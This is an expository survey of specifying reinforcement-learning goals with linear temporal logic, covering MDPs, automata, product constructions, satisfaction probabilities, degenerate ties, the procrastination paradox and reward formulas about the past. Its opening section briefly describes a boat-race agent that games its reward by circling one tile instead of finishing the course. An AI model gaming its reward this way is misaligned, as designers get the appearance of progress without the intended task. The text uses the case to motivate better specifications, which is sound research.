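# Specifying goals with temporal logic for agents in stochastic environments

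## Agents, chance and temporal formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Its formulas combine statements about single moments, such as "the robot is at the dock", with operators like "eventually", "always" and "until". Each formula is either true or false of a whole course of events. Amir Pnueli proposed the logic in 1977 for checking computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, have since adopted it to state what the agent should achieve.

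Most of that field states tasks as rewards, which are numbers that the agent receives at each step and learns to collect. Good rewards are hard to choose. Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever its boat enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learns to shuttle back and forth over one tile and never completes the course. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such problems to the fact that a reward function must both define the task and guide the learning. For a warehouse robot that must bring boxes to a target without hitting obstacles, they write only the task, as "eventually g and always not o", where g stands for the target and o for an obstacle.

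### Environments, policies and runs

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state s₀ and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. They depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually knows S and A but must learn about P by acting.

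Most of what follows uses one small example. A robot starts in a hall and can move between the hall, a flight of stairs and a dock. In the hall it can *rush*, which takes it to the dock with probability 0.8 and onto the stairs with probability 0.2, or *creep*, which takes it to the dock with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves it in the hall. Every action on the stairs leads back to the hall, and every action at the dock leaves the robot there.

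The dock is therefore an absorbing state, one that the agent never leaves after entering it. Absorbing states allow a theory of infinite sequences to cover finished tasks. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) treats programs the same way, repeating a halted program's last state for ever to make the computation infinite.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, or for setting the probability of each action. The simplest policies depend only on the present state ("always rush"). Others depend on the whole history of states and actions, such as "creep until the first visit to the stairs, then rush". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) allows both kinds, because the best policy for a temporal formula may need the history.

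Once the policy is fixed, the sequence of states depends only on chance. Each infinite sequence that can result is called a run, and each policy determines a probability distribution over runs. Under "always rush", for example, the run hall, dock, dock, dock… has probability 0.8, and the run hall, stairs, hall, dock, dock… has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Formulas are about propositions, and a labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that hold there. In the example, the dock has the label *dock*, the stairs have the label *stairs*, and the hall has no label. In a real building, a thousand positions might share the label *stairs*, and a formula about stairs could be used unchanged in the building next door. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, consider this the main advantage. They compare a task specification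 to a program that should work on every input, with the environment as the input and the policy as the output. Labels can also be placed on transitions, as in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024), which lets a formula mention actions too ("reach this state without ever taking that action").

### Two ways of adding up rewards

A reward function assigns a number to each state or transition. A run then yields an infinite sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and there are two common ways to turn this sequence into a single score for the policy.

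The discounted reward is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward shrinks by the factor γ for every step of delay. The limit-average reward is the long-run reward per step: take the expected value of (r₀ + … + rₜ₋₁)/t and let t grow without end. (If the averages never settle, the definition takes the lower limit.)

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the dock and 0 elsewhere, and let γ be 0.9. "Always rush" has a discounted reward of about 8.6 and "always creep" has about 4.7, since the rushing robot tends to arrive much earlier, even when it has to go round by the stairs. Both have a limit-average reward of exactly 1, because each robot reaches the dock with probability 1 and stays there, and a finite delay does not change an average over infinitely many steps.

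### The formulas and what they mean

LTL formulas grow from atomic propositions by a short list of rules. In the grammar that Yang and colleagues give, with a standing for any atomic proposition,

φ ::= a | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | G φ | F φ | φ U φ.

The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ are the ordinary "not", "and" and "or". X means "next", G "always" (globally), F "eventually" (in the future) and U "until". Many papers write ○, □ and ◇ for X, G and F.

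For the exact meaning, let w be the sequence of label sets along a run, w[0] the set at the first step, and w[j:] what remains of the sequence from step j on. Then:

- a is true of w when a belongs to w[0];
- X φ is true of w when φ is true of w[1:];
- φ U ψ is true of w when there is some step j ≥ 0 such that ψ is true of w[j:], and φ is true of w[k:] for every k before j.

The other two operators are abbreviations. F φ stands for "true U φ", whose first part always holds, and G φ stands for ¬F ¬φ, which means there is no step where φ fails.

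"Until" has a more precise meaning in temporal logic than in English. The formula p U q is false if q never happens, even if p always holds. If q holds at step 0, the formula is true even if p never holds. p need not hold after q has happened, so a robot that must avoid the stairs until it reaches the dock may use them afterwards. Manna and Pnueli split the operator into the weaker "p unless q", which is also true if p holds for ever, and F q. A run satisfies p U q exactly when it satisfies both.

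The first four rows below follow Littman and colleagues, who match formulas to textbook reinforcement learning exercises. The last row's task, repeated monitoring of an area, is an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues.

| Formula | Reading | Task |
|---|---|---|
| F p | p holds at some step | Mountain car: get the car to the top of the hill |
| G p | p holds at every step | Cart-pole: move the cart so that the pole on it stays up |
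| p U q | q holds at some step, and p at every step before it | Grid world: get to the goal square without touching the bad square on the way |
| FG p | in the end p holds for ever | Pendulum swing-up: bring the pendulum upright and keep it there |
| GF p | p holds again and again, without end | Patrol: keep coming back to inspect an area |

GF and FG are easy to confuse. If a lamp is lit at every even step and dark at every odd one, the run satisfies GF *lit* but violates FG *lit*. Any run that satisfies FG *lit* also satisfies GF *lit*, because a lamp that eventually stays lit is lit infinitely often.

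Nesting temporal operators can specify the order of events. The formula F(*pickup* ∧ F *delivery*) requires a taxi to pick up a passenger and then deliver her, whereas F *pickup* ∧ F *delivery* accepts the two events in either order. Alechina and Logan also use a nested formula for the boat race. For the tile at which the boat should head up, they require G(*up* → X(¬*up* U *right*)), with similar conditions for the other three tiles. Whenever the boat has been on the *up* tile, it must reach the *right* tile before it comes back, so the shuttling boat violates the formula on its first return. An English "until" does not always need U, and they write the Minecraft instruction "if it is night, stay in the shed until daylight" as G(*night* → *shed*).

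### Satisfaction probability

A formula is true or false of a single run, but a policy can produce many different runs. The natural score for a policy is therefore its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the formula. Like expected reward, this is an expected value, where each run has value 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The sole objective of an agent with an LTL goal is to maximise this probability.

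"Always rush" satisfies the goal ¬*stairs* U *dock* with probability 0.8, because a single slip onto the stairs before docking violates it. "Always creep" satisfies it with probability 1. The probability that the creeping robot is still in the hall after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 12 per cent after 20 steps but goes to zero as n grows, and the formula has no time limit.

Jothimurugan and colleagues give a similar example for the goal "eventually reach s₁". One action leads immediately to either s₁ or a dead end with equal probability, so its satisfaction probability is 0.5. The other leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for s₁ with probability ε at each step. Its satisfaction probability is 1 for every ε above zero, however long the expected wait.

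### An automaton for the dock

To tell whether a run satisfies ¬*stairs* U *dock*, an observer who watches it step by step needs to keep very little in mind. It is enough to know whether the matter is still open and, if not, how it ended. An automaton is a finite memory of this kind. It reads the labels of one state after another and changes its own state by a fixed rule. For this formula it has three states:

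- In *pending*, where it begins, it moves to *accepting* if the label *dock* holds. If *dock* does not hold and *stairs* does, it moves to *rejecting*. If neither holds, it remains in *pending*.
- *Accepting* is absorbing.
- *Rejecting* is absorbing.

The order of the tests in the first line matters if the dock is on the stairs. "Until" forbids the stairs only before docking, so reaching a dock on the stairs counts as success.

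A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton reaches *accepting*. It violates the formula if the automaton reaches *rejecting* or never leaves *pending*, as happens when the robot stays in the hall for ever.

Other formulas, such as GF p, cannot be fulfilled by any single visit. Automata for these formulas accept or reject a run according to the states it visits infinitely often. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* uses deterministic Rabin automata, which have a list of pairs (A, R) of sets of states. A Rabin automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state in A infinitely often and every state in R only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton. The automaton for the dock is a Rabin automaton with a single pair, in which A contains only *accepting* and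 R is empty.

### Combining the automaton with the environment

The product MDP runs the environment and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the agent's location and q is the automaton's state. Let L be the labelling function and δ the automaton's transition rule. Action a leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and with probability 0 otherwise. The agent therefore moves with the same probabilities as in the original environment, and the automaton then reads the labels of the new location.

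Three places and three automaton states make nine pairs. The robot can reach only five of them from its start.

| Product state | After *rush* | After *creep* |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, pending) | (dock, accepting) 0.8; (stairs, rejecting) 0.2 | (dock, accepting) 0.1; (hall, pending) 0.9 |
| (stairs, rejecting) | (hall, rejecting) 1 | (hall, rejecting) 1 |
| (hall, rejecting) | (dock, rejecting) 0.8; (stairs, rejecting) 0.2 | (dock, rejecting) 0.1; (hall, rejecting) 0.9 |
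| (dock, accepting) | (dock, accepting) 1 | (dock, accepting) 1 |
| (dock, rejecting) | (dock, rejecting) 1 | (dock, rejecting) 1 |

The hall and the dock now each appear twice. A robot that came straight to the dock and one that came by way of the stairs end in the same state in the original environment, but in different states in the product. The transition probabilities are unchanged. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and every policy has the same satisfaction probability in both.

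The difference matters when choosing rewards for the robot. With a reward of 1 per step at the dock, "always rush" and "always creep" had the same limit-average reward, although "always rush" breaks the formula a fifth of the time. Changing the rewards for hall, stairs and dock would not help, because both policies end at the dock with probability 1, and a penalty for the stairs, incurred only finitely often, vanishes from the average. In the product, one can give a reward of 1 per step in (dock, accepting) and 0 everywhere else. The limit-average rewards are then 0.8 for "always rush" and 1 for "always creep", exactly their satisfaction probabilities. Littman and colleagues similarly point out that this bit of memory lets a designer penalise only the first bad state. Discounting, however, still favours the faster and less reliable policy, since the discounted rewards on the product, again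 with γ = 0.9, are 7.2 for "always rush" and about 4.7 for "always creep".

Here the memory improved the reward, but the best policy, "always creep", did not need it. Other tasks require a policy with memory. Jothimurugan and colleagues mention the task of going from s to t and then back to s, where the right direction at a point along the way depends on whether the agent has already reached t. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* gives an even smaller example. A car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station, from which it returns to its starting place, and it should visit the station exactly once. The formula is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p), where p means that the car is at the station. A policy that looks only at the present state is certain to fail, because it either never sends the car to the station or gives the trip some fixed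 chance each time and so sends the car there repeatedly. On the product, whose states record whether the visit has taken place, a policy can simply send the car to the station if it has not yet been there and keep it in place otherwise. Researchers also build this kind of memory into the reward function itself and call the result a reward machine.

### Formulas by what a finite observation can settle

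Once an observer sees the robot reach the dock without having entered the stairs, ¬*stairs* U *dock* is true however the run continues. While the robot is still in the hall, the formula could turn out true or false. Manna and Pnueli built a classification on such differences. They start from a set of "good" finite sequences and ask how many of a run's prefixes must belong to it.

A property is a *safety* property if all beginnings must be good. The standard formula is G a, which a single step without a refutes and no finite observation can confirm. A property is a *guarantee* property if one good beginning is enough. Its standard formula is F a, which a finite observation can confirm but never refute. The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. Two classes are higher in the hierarchy. *Recurrence* requires infinitely many good beginnings, as in GF a, and *persistence*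 requires all but finitely many to be good, as in FG a. No finite observation can confirm or refute these two formulas.

The until goal is a guarantee property. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for Spot, a software library that translates formulas into automata, classifies a U b this way. The robot's goal is not a safety property, even though one step on the stairs violates it, because a robot that waits in the hall forever also violates it, and every finite beginning of that run could still have led to success.

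Formulas that belong to both classes are *finitary*. Yang and colleagues define them by a horizon, a number H such that the first H steps of any run decide whether the formula is true. Their example is a ∧ X a, "a holds now and at the next step", with H = 2. The name can mislead because Manna and Pnueli call any set of finite sequences finitary. Spot has no name for the class.

Plain LTL can express a time limit only by writing out each step. "a holds for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, the last of which has 99 X's before the a. "Reach the dock within 20 steps, and avoid the stairs until then" is a finitary goal that also needs a long formula. The robot that waits in the hall has failed this goal once the twentieth step is over.

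## 1977 to 1998: why unbounded goals stop guiding an agent once chance enters

LTL began without probabilities. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted a way to prove that programs work, including those, such as operating systems, that halt only when something has gone wrong. Proofs at the time usually related a program's final output to its input, but an operating system has no final output. Pnueli reduced correctness to two ideas that apply whether or not a program halts. *Invariance* means that a property holds throughout every execution, for instance that two processes are never in their critical sections at once. *Eventuality* means that whenever p occurs, q follows sooner or later, for instance that the system grants every request for a resource. In his notation, which has F and G but not yet U, eventuality is G(p → F q).

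An execution is any sequence of states that the program's transition rule allows. When several processes run side by side, the rule doesn't specify which of them moves next, so one program has many executions, and a correct program must satisfy the formula on all of them. A program that fails on one execution is as incorrect as one that fails on all of them. Pnueli meant the framework to cover anything that develops in discrete steps, and his examples include "Robot driving programs".

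He deliberately left out time limits, treating whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds as a separate, quantitative question. He also thought an explicit clock variable was too powerful, because it obscured which properties of time a proof needs.

Without chance, a guarantee that q will eventually hold implies a deadline, even if the formula contains none, provided that each state has finitely many possible successors. Let s be a state from which every execution eventually reaches q. Then there is a number n such that every execution from s reaches q within n steps. The proof uses König's lemma, a theorem about infinite trees that one of Pnueli's completeness proofs also relies on. If no such n existed, there would be executions from s that avoid q for 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on. Together they would form an infinite tree with finite branching. By the lemma, this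 tree would have an infinite branch, which would be an execution that never reaches q, contradicting the assumption.

The creeping robot has no such deadline, although it docks with probability 1. It fails Pnueli's original standard because a run in which it stays in the hall forever is possible.

### From every run to almost every run

Randomised algorithms made the original standard too strict. An excellent algorithm that tosses coins may still never finish on some possible sequence of tosses. In the early 1980s, researchers therefore began to call a probabilistic program correct if it satisfied its formula with probability 1. Vardi (1985), in *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs*, studied programs that combine chance with choice. In his model, the next state is random at some states, and at others it is picked by a *scheduler*, which is the same thing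 as a policy and may use the whole history so far. Vardi also showed that the set of runs satisfying any LTL formula has a well-defined probability under every scheduler.

Ten years later, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis gave a procedure that takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and quadratic in the size of the program. Vardi's general procedure took triply exponential time, and he had since found an error in a shortcut that would have made it faster. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis also proved that the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. A formula of length n can require an automaton with about 2ⁿ states, and removing enough of its nondeterminism can add another exponential. They point out that programs tend to be large and specifications short, so the dependence on program size matters more in practice. When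 no choices remain, as when an agent follows a fixed policy with finite memory, they can compute the exact satisfaction probability in time polynomial in the size of the program.

A program passes their test only if the formula has probability 1 under every scheduler, including the least favorable one. An agent with a goal, by contrast, is itself the scheduler and wants the best case. The same mathematics applies to both, because the lowest probability of φ across all schedulers is 1 minus the highest probability of ¬φ.

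Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in a tutorial on probabilistic model checking, describe model checking as building a model of a system and automatically testing it against properties such as "the system always eventually delivers an acknowledgement to a request". Learning that two designs both satisfy this property with probability 1 is good news for an engineer, but an agent that learns the same about two policies still has to choose between them.

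### Solving a known environment

If the agent knows all the transition probabilities, it can find a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal. The method relies on a fact about what can happen forever in a finite MDP.

Luca de Alfaro's *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (1998) defines an *end component* as a set of states C, with a non-empty set of permitted actions for each state, that meets two conditions. No permitted action can lead out of C, and the agent can get from any state in C to any other by permitted actions. Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often on a run form an end component with probability 1. This is because if the agent takes an action infinitely often, and the action has a fixed positive chance of leading to some state, then with probability 1 the agent also reaches that state infinitely often. So a run cannot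 keep using an action that might lead out of C without leaving C again and again.

The calculation then has three steps.

1. Form the product of the environment and a deterministic automaton for the formula, as in the dock example.
2. Find the end components in which the agent can satisfy the formula. For a Rabin automaton, these are the ones that contain a state from A and no state from R for at least one of its pairs. An agent that enters such a component and chooses at random among the permitted actions visits every state in it infinitely often, with probability 1. Let W be the union of these components.
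3. Maximise the probability of reaching W. If x(s) is the highest such probability from state s, then x(s) = 1 for s in W, x(s) = 0 where W is out of reach, and everywhere else

x(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) x(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. If the equations have more than one solution, the smallest is the right one.

For ¬*stairs* U *dock*, W contains only (dock, accepting). The state (hall, pending) is not an end component on its own, even for the creeping robot, because creeping leaves it with probability 0.1. The equation for that state is x = max(0.8, 0.1 + 0.9x), and its only solution is x = 1, which the robot achieves by creeping.

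Pnueli already had a similar test for finite-state programs. To check that q always follows p, he deleted every state where q holds and looked for an infinite execution starting from a remaining state where p holds. End components adapt this search to environments where chance can push the agent out of a loop.

The method always finds a best policy. Whether "best" means anything depends on how much the satisfaction probabilities differ.

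### Two patrols and two ways of docking

Suppose the robot now patrols a building with open stairwells and can take either of two routes. At each step, it has a 1 per cent chance of falling on the outer route and a 0.1 per cent chance on the inner route. Its goal is G *safe*, so one fall violates the formula permanently, even if someone carries the robot back upstairs.

When the goal is F *dock*, the robot can line itself up with the charger in two ways. The quick manoeuvre succeeds with probability 0.5 at each step, and the clumsy one with probability 0.01. The robot tries again after each failure.

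| Steps | Safe so far, outer route | Safe so far, inner route | Docked by then, quick | Docked by then, clumsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | over 99.99% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | over 99.99% | 99.996% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Any owner of the robot would choose the inner route and the quick manoeuvre. On the inner route, the robot takes an average of 1,000 steps before falling, rather than 100, and the quick manoeuvre takes an average of 2 steps, rather than 100. The satisfaction probabilities in the last row do not reflect either difference.

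### Ties at zero

Every other policy ties with the two patrol routes. If each step carries a risk of at least 0.1 per cent, the chance of surviving n steps is at most 0.999ⁿ, however the robot mixes the two routes, and this goes to zero as n grows. A robot that drives straight over the edge also has satisfaction probability 0. All policies are therefore optimal for G *safe*, and a planner could correctly return the one that drives over the edge.

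This happens in every finite MDP where the agent cannot reach a state with a risk-free policy. In such an MDP, there are a number of steps N and a probability ε > 0 such that every policy, from every reachable safe state, has at least an ε chance of a fall within the next N steps. The chance of surviving k such periods is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which again goes to zero as k grows. This holds for any positive ε, even one in a billion.

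Once there is a region of zero risk, the same formula ranks policies sensibly. Suppose each route leads to a dock where the robot can remain for ever without danger, after 10 steps on the outer route and 200 on the inner one. The chance of staying safe for ever is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, by the outer route and 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819, by the inner one. The outer route is better in this case, although each step on it is ten times as dangerous, because the robot spends so much less time on it. What the formula measures is the total risk before the robot arrives in the safe region. If there is no such region, the total is always certain death, and the rate at which the robot approaches it has no effect. (The value can also jump from 0 to 1 when a tiny risk becomes exactly zero, which became a subject of later work.)

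A second requirement can again make all policies rank equally. Suppose the robot must also inspect a landing repeatedly, so that the goal is G *safe* ∧ GF *landing*, and every trip to the landing carries some risk of a fall. No end component now satisfies both halves of the formula, so W is empty. A robot that parks at the dock violates the inspection requirement, and one that keeps patrolling will eventually fall, so both satisfy the formula with probability 0, as does a robot that drives over the edge. Adding the inspections has therefore removed the robot's incentive to stay safe.

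### Ties at one

Delay costs nothing under F *dock*. The clumsy manoeuvre is as good as the quick one, and so is a policy that stands still for a million steps and then begins to dock. The robot can even postpone so much that its average docking time is infinite. At step n, let it attempt the quick manoeuvre with probability 2/(n + 1) and otherwise stand still, so that its chance of docking is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance that it is still undocked after n steps is

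(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

This goes to zero, so the robot docks with probability 1. But the expected number of steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The policy is still optimal when judged by the probability of satisfying the goal.

If the robot's chance of docking at step n is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the chance that it never docks is exactly one half. In general, when the only alternative to docking is to try again, the robot docks with probability 1 if and only if its chances at successive steps add up to infinity or one of them is 1. The formula distinguishes policies that meet this condition from those that don't, but it treats all policies that meet it alike, whether the robot docks at once or has an infinite average docking time.

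Hazards restore the ranking here too. Suppose that at each step of either manoeuvre the robot also has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling and breaking. The quick manoeuvre now succeeds with probability 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998, and the clumsy one with probability 0.01/0.011, or about 0.909. The robot should choose the quick one because every extra step is another chance to fall. Its preference for speed comes entirely from the hazard. If only the quick manoeuvre carried this risk, the clumsy one would be optimal even with a success rate of one in a billion per step, because any loss of probability, however small, outweighs any delay.

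An unbounded "eventually" may be a good objective for tasks where an agent can fail irreversibly at any point, such as moving through a building full of things that break permanently. Ties between policies become a serious problem in more forgiving environments, where the agent can always try again.

### When waiting never looks like a loss

A robot that never docks satisfies F *dock* with probability 0, so the formula rules out waiting for ever. But an agent can still wait for ever if it rejects only actions that lower the best probability still achievable.

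Two states are enough to show this. The robot is either *outside* or at the *dock*, which is absorbing. Outside, it can *wait*, which leaves it where it is, or *enter*, which takes it to the dock with certainty. Let v be the highest achievable probability of docking from outside. If the robot waits, the best it can do afterwards is again v, and if it enters, it has succeeded. The equation is therefore

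v = max(v, 1).

This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Every number from 1 upwards solves it, but v is a probability, so it must be 1. Waiting and entering are therefore both worth 1, and the robot that checks for losses finds none in waiting, at this step or any later one.

The value v describes only what the robot *could* still achieve. For the policy "always wait", the corresponding equation is u = u. Every number solves it, so the equation doesn't determine the true value, which is 0.

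If entering can fail, the extra solutions can make waiting look better than entering. Suppose there is a third state, *broken*, and entering leads to the dock with probability 0.8 and otherwise breaks the robot for good. The equation becomes v = max(v, 0.8). Every number from 0.8 to 1 is a solution, and the true value is the smallest, 0.8. Value iteration, a standard method that starts with a guess and applies the equation repeatedly, finds 0.8 in one round if the guess is 0. If the guess is 1, the value never changes, and the robot waits because it rates waiting at 1 and entering at 0.8. With a discount factor γ below 1, the first equation would be v = max(γv, 1), whose only solution is 1, and waiting would be worth γ.

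Verification has two ways around the problem. The first is in how the planner computes a policy. Among the actions that preserve the best achievable probability, it can choose one that also has a chance of bringing the agent a step nearer to W. If it does this in every state outside W from which W can be reached, the policy is optimal. The second is to assume fairness. Pnueli's proofs for concurrent programs assume a fair scheduler, one that does not neglect any process indefinitely. If *enter* were a process in such a program, fairness would exclude the run outside, outside, outside… This assumption is reasonable when an operating system decides which process runs next, but nothing imposes fairness on an agent that picks its own actions.

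For "always" goals, checking each action for losses is enough. Let v(s) be the best achievable chance of staying safe forever from state s, with v = 0 after a fall, and let v₀ be its value at the start. If each action preserves v on average, the expected value of v after n steps is still v₀. Since v is at most 1 while the robot is safe and 0 after a fall, the chance that the robot is still safe after n steps is at least v₀. This holds for every n, so the chance of staying safe forever is also at least v₀.

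For "eventually" goals, the same reasoning gives an upper bound where a lower bound is needed. It shows that the chance of having docked by step n is at most v₀. The waiting robot satisfies this bound, since v₀ is 1 and its chance of having docked is always 0.

### The procrastination paradox

A similar failure appeared in research on agents that build or trust successors. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports results from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of advanced AI. In the paradox, an endless line of agents, one for each time step, all want somebody to press a button at some time. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. Each also trusts that whatever its successor proves is true.

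The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that someone will.

In a finite line, the last agent has no successor to rely on and must press, which makes the earlier agents' confidence justified. The infinite line has no such end. The robot outside the dock behaves much the same way. If it has exactly three steps left and the quick manoeuvre, its chance of docking is 0.875 if it starts now and 0.75 if it waits one step, so it should start now. With endless time, both chances are 1. (A time limit does not remove every tie. A robot that can enter with certainty may still leave it to the last step.)

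The theorem behind Yudkowsky's note, which he credits to Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, concerns infinite sequences of formal theories that extend Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. If each theory proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true, then all of them have only *nonstandard* models. A nonstandard model obeys the axioms but also contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number. In such a model, it can be true that some agent presses the button at step t even though no actual sequence of agents ever reaches that step, because t is one of the extra numbers.

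The robot resembles Yudkowsky's agents, but it makes a different mistake. The agents falsely believe that someone will press the button. The robot correctly believes at every step that it can still dock with probability 1, but it treats being able to dock as though it were as good as docking. Better logic might therefore correct the agents' mistake without correcting the robot's.

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a reply from the same workshop, developed with Paul Christiano, in which each theory has to prove less about its successor. The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom: "if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent", where ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory. Whether a particular n encodes such a proof can be checked mechanically.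 If ZFC is consistent, the check never finds one, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. Unlike the theories in the original construction, all of these are sound.

Trusting that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for some goals but not for others. It is enough for goals that can be written as Π₁ statements, meaning statements that every number passes some mechanical check. If such a statement is false, the successor's theory can verify a specific counterexample, so a successor that proved the statement would contradict itself. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a bounded computation can check whether the world has survived up to a given time. This is an "always" goal. "Someone presses the button" is an "eventually" goal, which no finite stretch of inaction refutes, so the construction gives no corresponding assurance. The robot's goals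 divided the same way, since checking for losses was enough for staying safe but not for docking.

Later research on trust between agents moved from proof to probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recall in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that the earlier logical agents were limited by Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent theory of this kind from proving in general that its own proofs are reliable. Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents who reason probabilistically do not face this obstacle. Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. But probabilistic reasoning alone does not stop an agent from postponing an unbounded goal. The robot outside the dock knows every probability exactly and still has no more reason to enter now than at the next step.

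## 1990 to 2013: fixed deadlines, finite runs and the first conversion into reward

A deadline rules out the robot that waits outside the dock forever, and it distinguishes a quick manoeuvre from a slow one. F≤k p means "p holds at some step from 0 to k", and G≤k p means "p holds at every step from 0 to k". Both can be defined using the bounded until, p U≤k q, which requires q at some step j ≤ k and p at every step before j. F≤k q is "true U≤k q", and G≤k p is ¬F≤k ¬p. Step 0 is the starting state, so a bound of k gives the agent k moves.

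Bounded operators add nothing that plain LTL could not express with enough X's, because a bounded until unfolds one step at a time:

p U≤0 q = q, and p U≤k q = q ∨ (p ∧ X(p U≤k−1 q)).

After k unfoldings no bounded operator is left, and what remains is a finitary formula. The bounded operators only make it shorter to write.

Pnueli had set response times aside as a separate, quantitative question. Ron Koymans brought them into the logic in 1990 with metric temporal logic, which he designed for real-time systems. He added a distance function that measures the time between two moments, along with versions of the temporal operators that use it, so a formula can express that a response must come within 10 milliseconds. When time is real-valued, no algorithm can decide for every formula of the full language whether some infinite timed run satisfies it. Counting time in whole steps avoids this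 problem because the formulas can then be expanded into LTL.

Four years later, Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which combines a bound on time with a bound on probability. Lecture slides for PRISM, a program that checks such formulas automatically, give the example send → P≥0.95 [true U≤10 deliver], which means that once a message has been sent, the probability of delivery within 10 steps must be at least 0.95. A formula of this kind sets a threshold that a policy either meets or misses. The quick docking manoeuvre satisfies P≥0.95 [F≤10 *dock*] and the clumsy one doesn't, but two policies with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999 would both satisfy it. An agent that maximises the probability still uses the 10-step limit but no longer needs the 0.95 threshold.

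### Rewarding what has just happened

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) connected temporal formulas to the rewards of an MDP. In its example, an agent should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it beforehand, perhaps within the last k steps. A reward that depends only on the present state cannot express this, because the state after a requested delivery may be identical to the state after an unrequested one.

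They wrote their formulas about the past because they thought an agent should be rewarded for what has happened. The operators mirror those of LTL. "Previously" looks one step back, "once" means at some step up to now, and "φ since ψ" means that ψ held at some step and φ has held at every step after it. A reward function is a list of formulas, each with a number attached. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true, and it maximises the discounted total.

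Stating the reward this way shows how many things "achieve G" can mean.

| The agent earns r at a step if… | What this encourages |
|---|---|
| G holds | Staying in G for as long as possible |
| G holds and has never held before | Reaching G once |
| G holds or has held before | Reaching G once, with payments at every step from then on |
| G holds and did not hold in the last k steps | Coming back to G from time to time |
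| G holds for the first time since a request, at most k steps after it | Answering each request in time |

The first row turns an achievement goal into a maintenance goal, perhaps without the designer noticing. The designer can also grade deadlines by assigning rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ for answering within one, two and three steps. An answer after one step then earns all three, an answer after two steps earns r₂ + r₃, and an answer after three steps earns r₃.

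Standard planning methods need rewards that depend only on the current state, so Bacchus and colleagues enlarge the state to make this true. They use *regression*, which works out what must have been true one step ago for a formula to be true now. For example, "once G" is true now if G holds now or if "once G" was already true one step ago. Their algorithm first collects every formula that might affect a future reward. The set of all subformulas of the reward formulas is always sufficient. The algorithm then labels each possible starting state with the collected formulas that are true there, follows every possible transition, works out the label of the state it reaches, and adds each new combination of state and label until no new ones appear. An optional last stage merges combinations that never lead to different rewards.

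Suppose an agent is rewarded for "Q now, and P two steps ago" in an environment with only the four states defined by P and Q. The agent must always remember whether P held one step ago, because at the next step that will be two steps ago. In the two states where Q holds, it must also remember whether P held two steps ago, because the present reward depends on it. The two states where Q is false therefore need 2 labels each and the two where Q holds need 4, which gives the enlarged MDP 12 states. Bacchus and colleagues prove that the enlarged MDP has the same transition probabilities as the original and gives the same reward for every history, so an optimal policy for one gives an optimal policy for the other.

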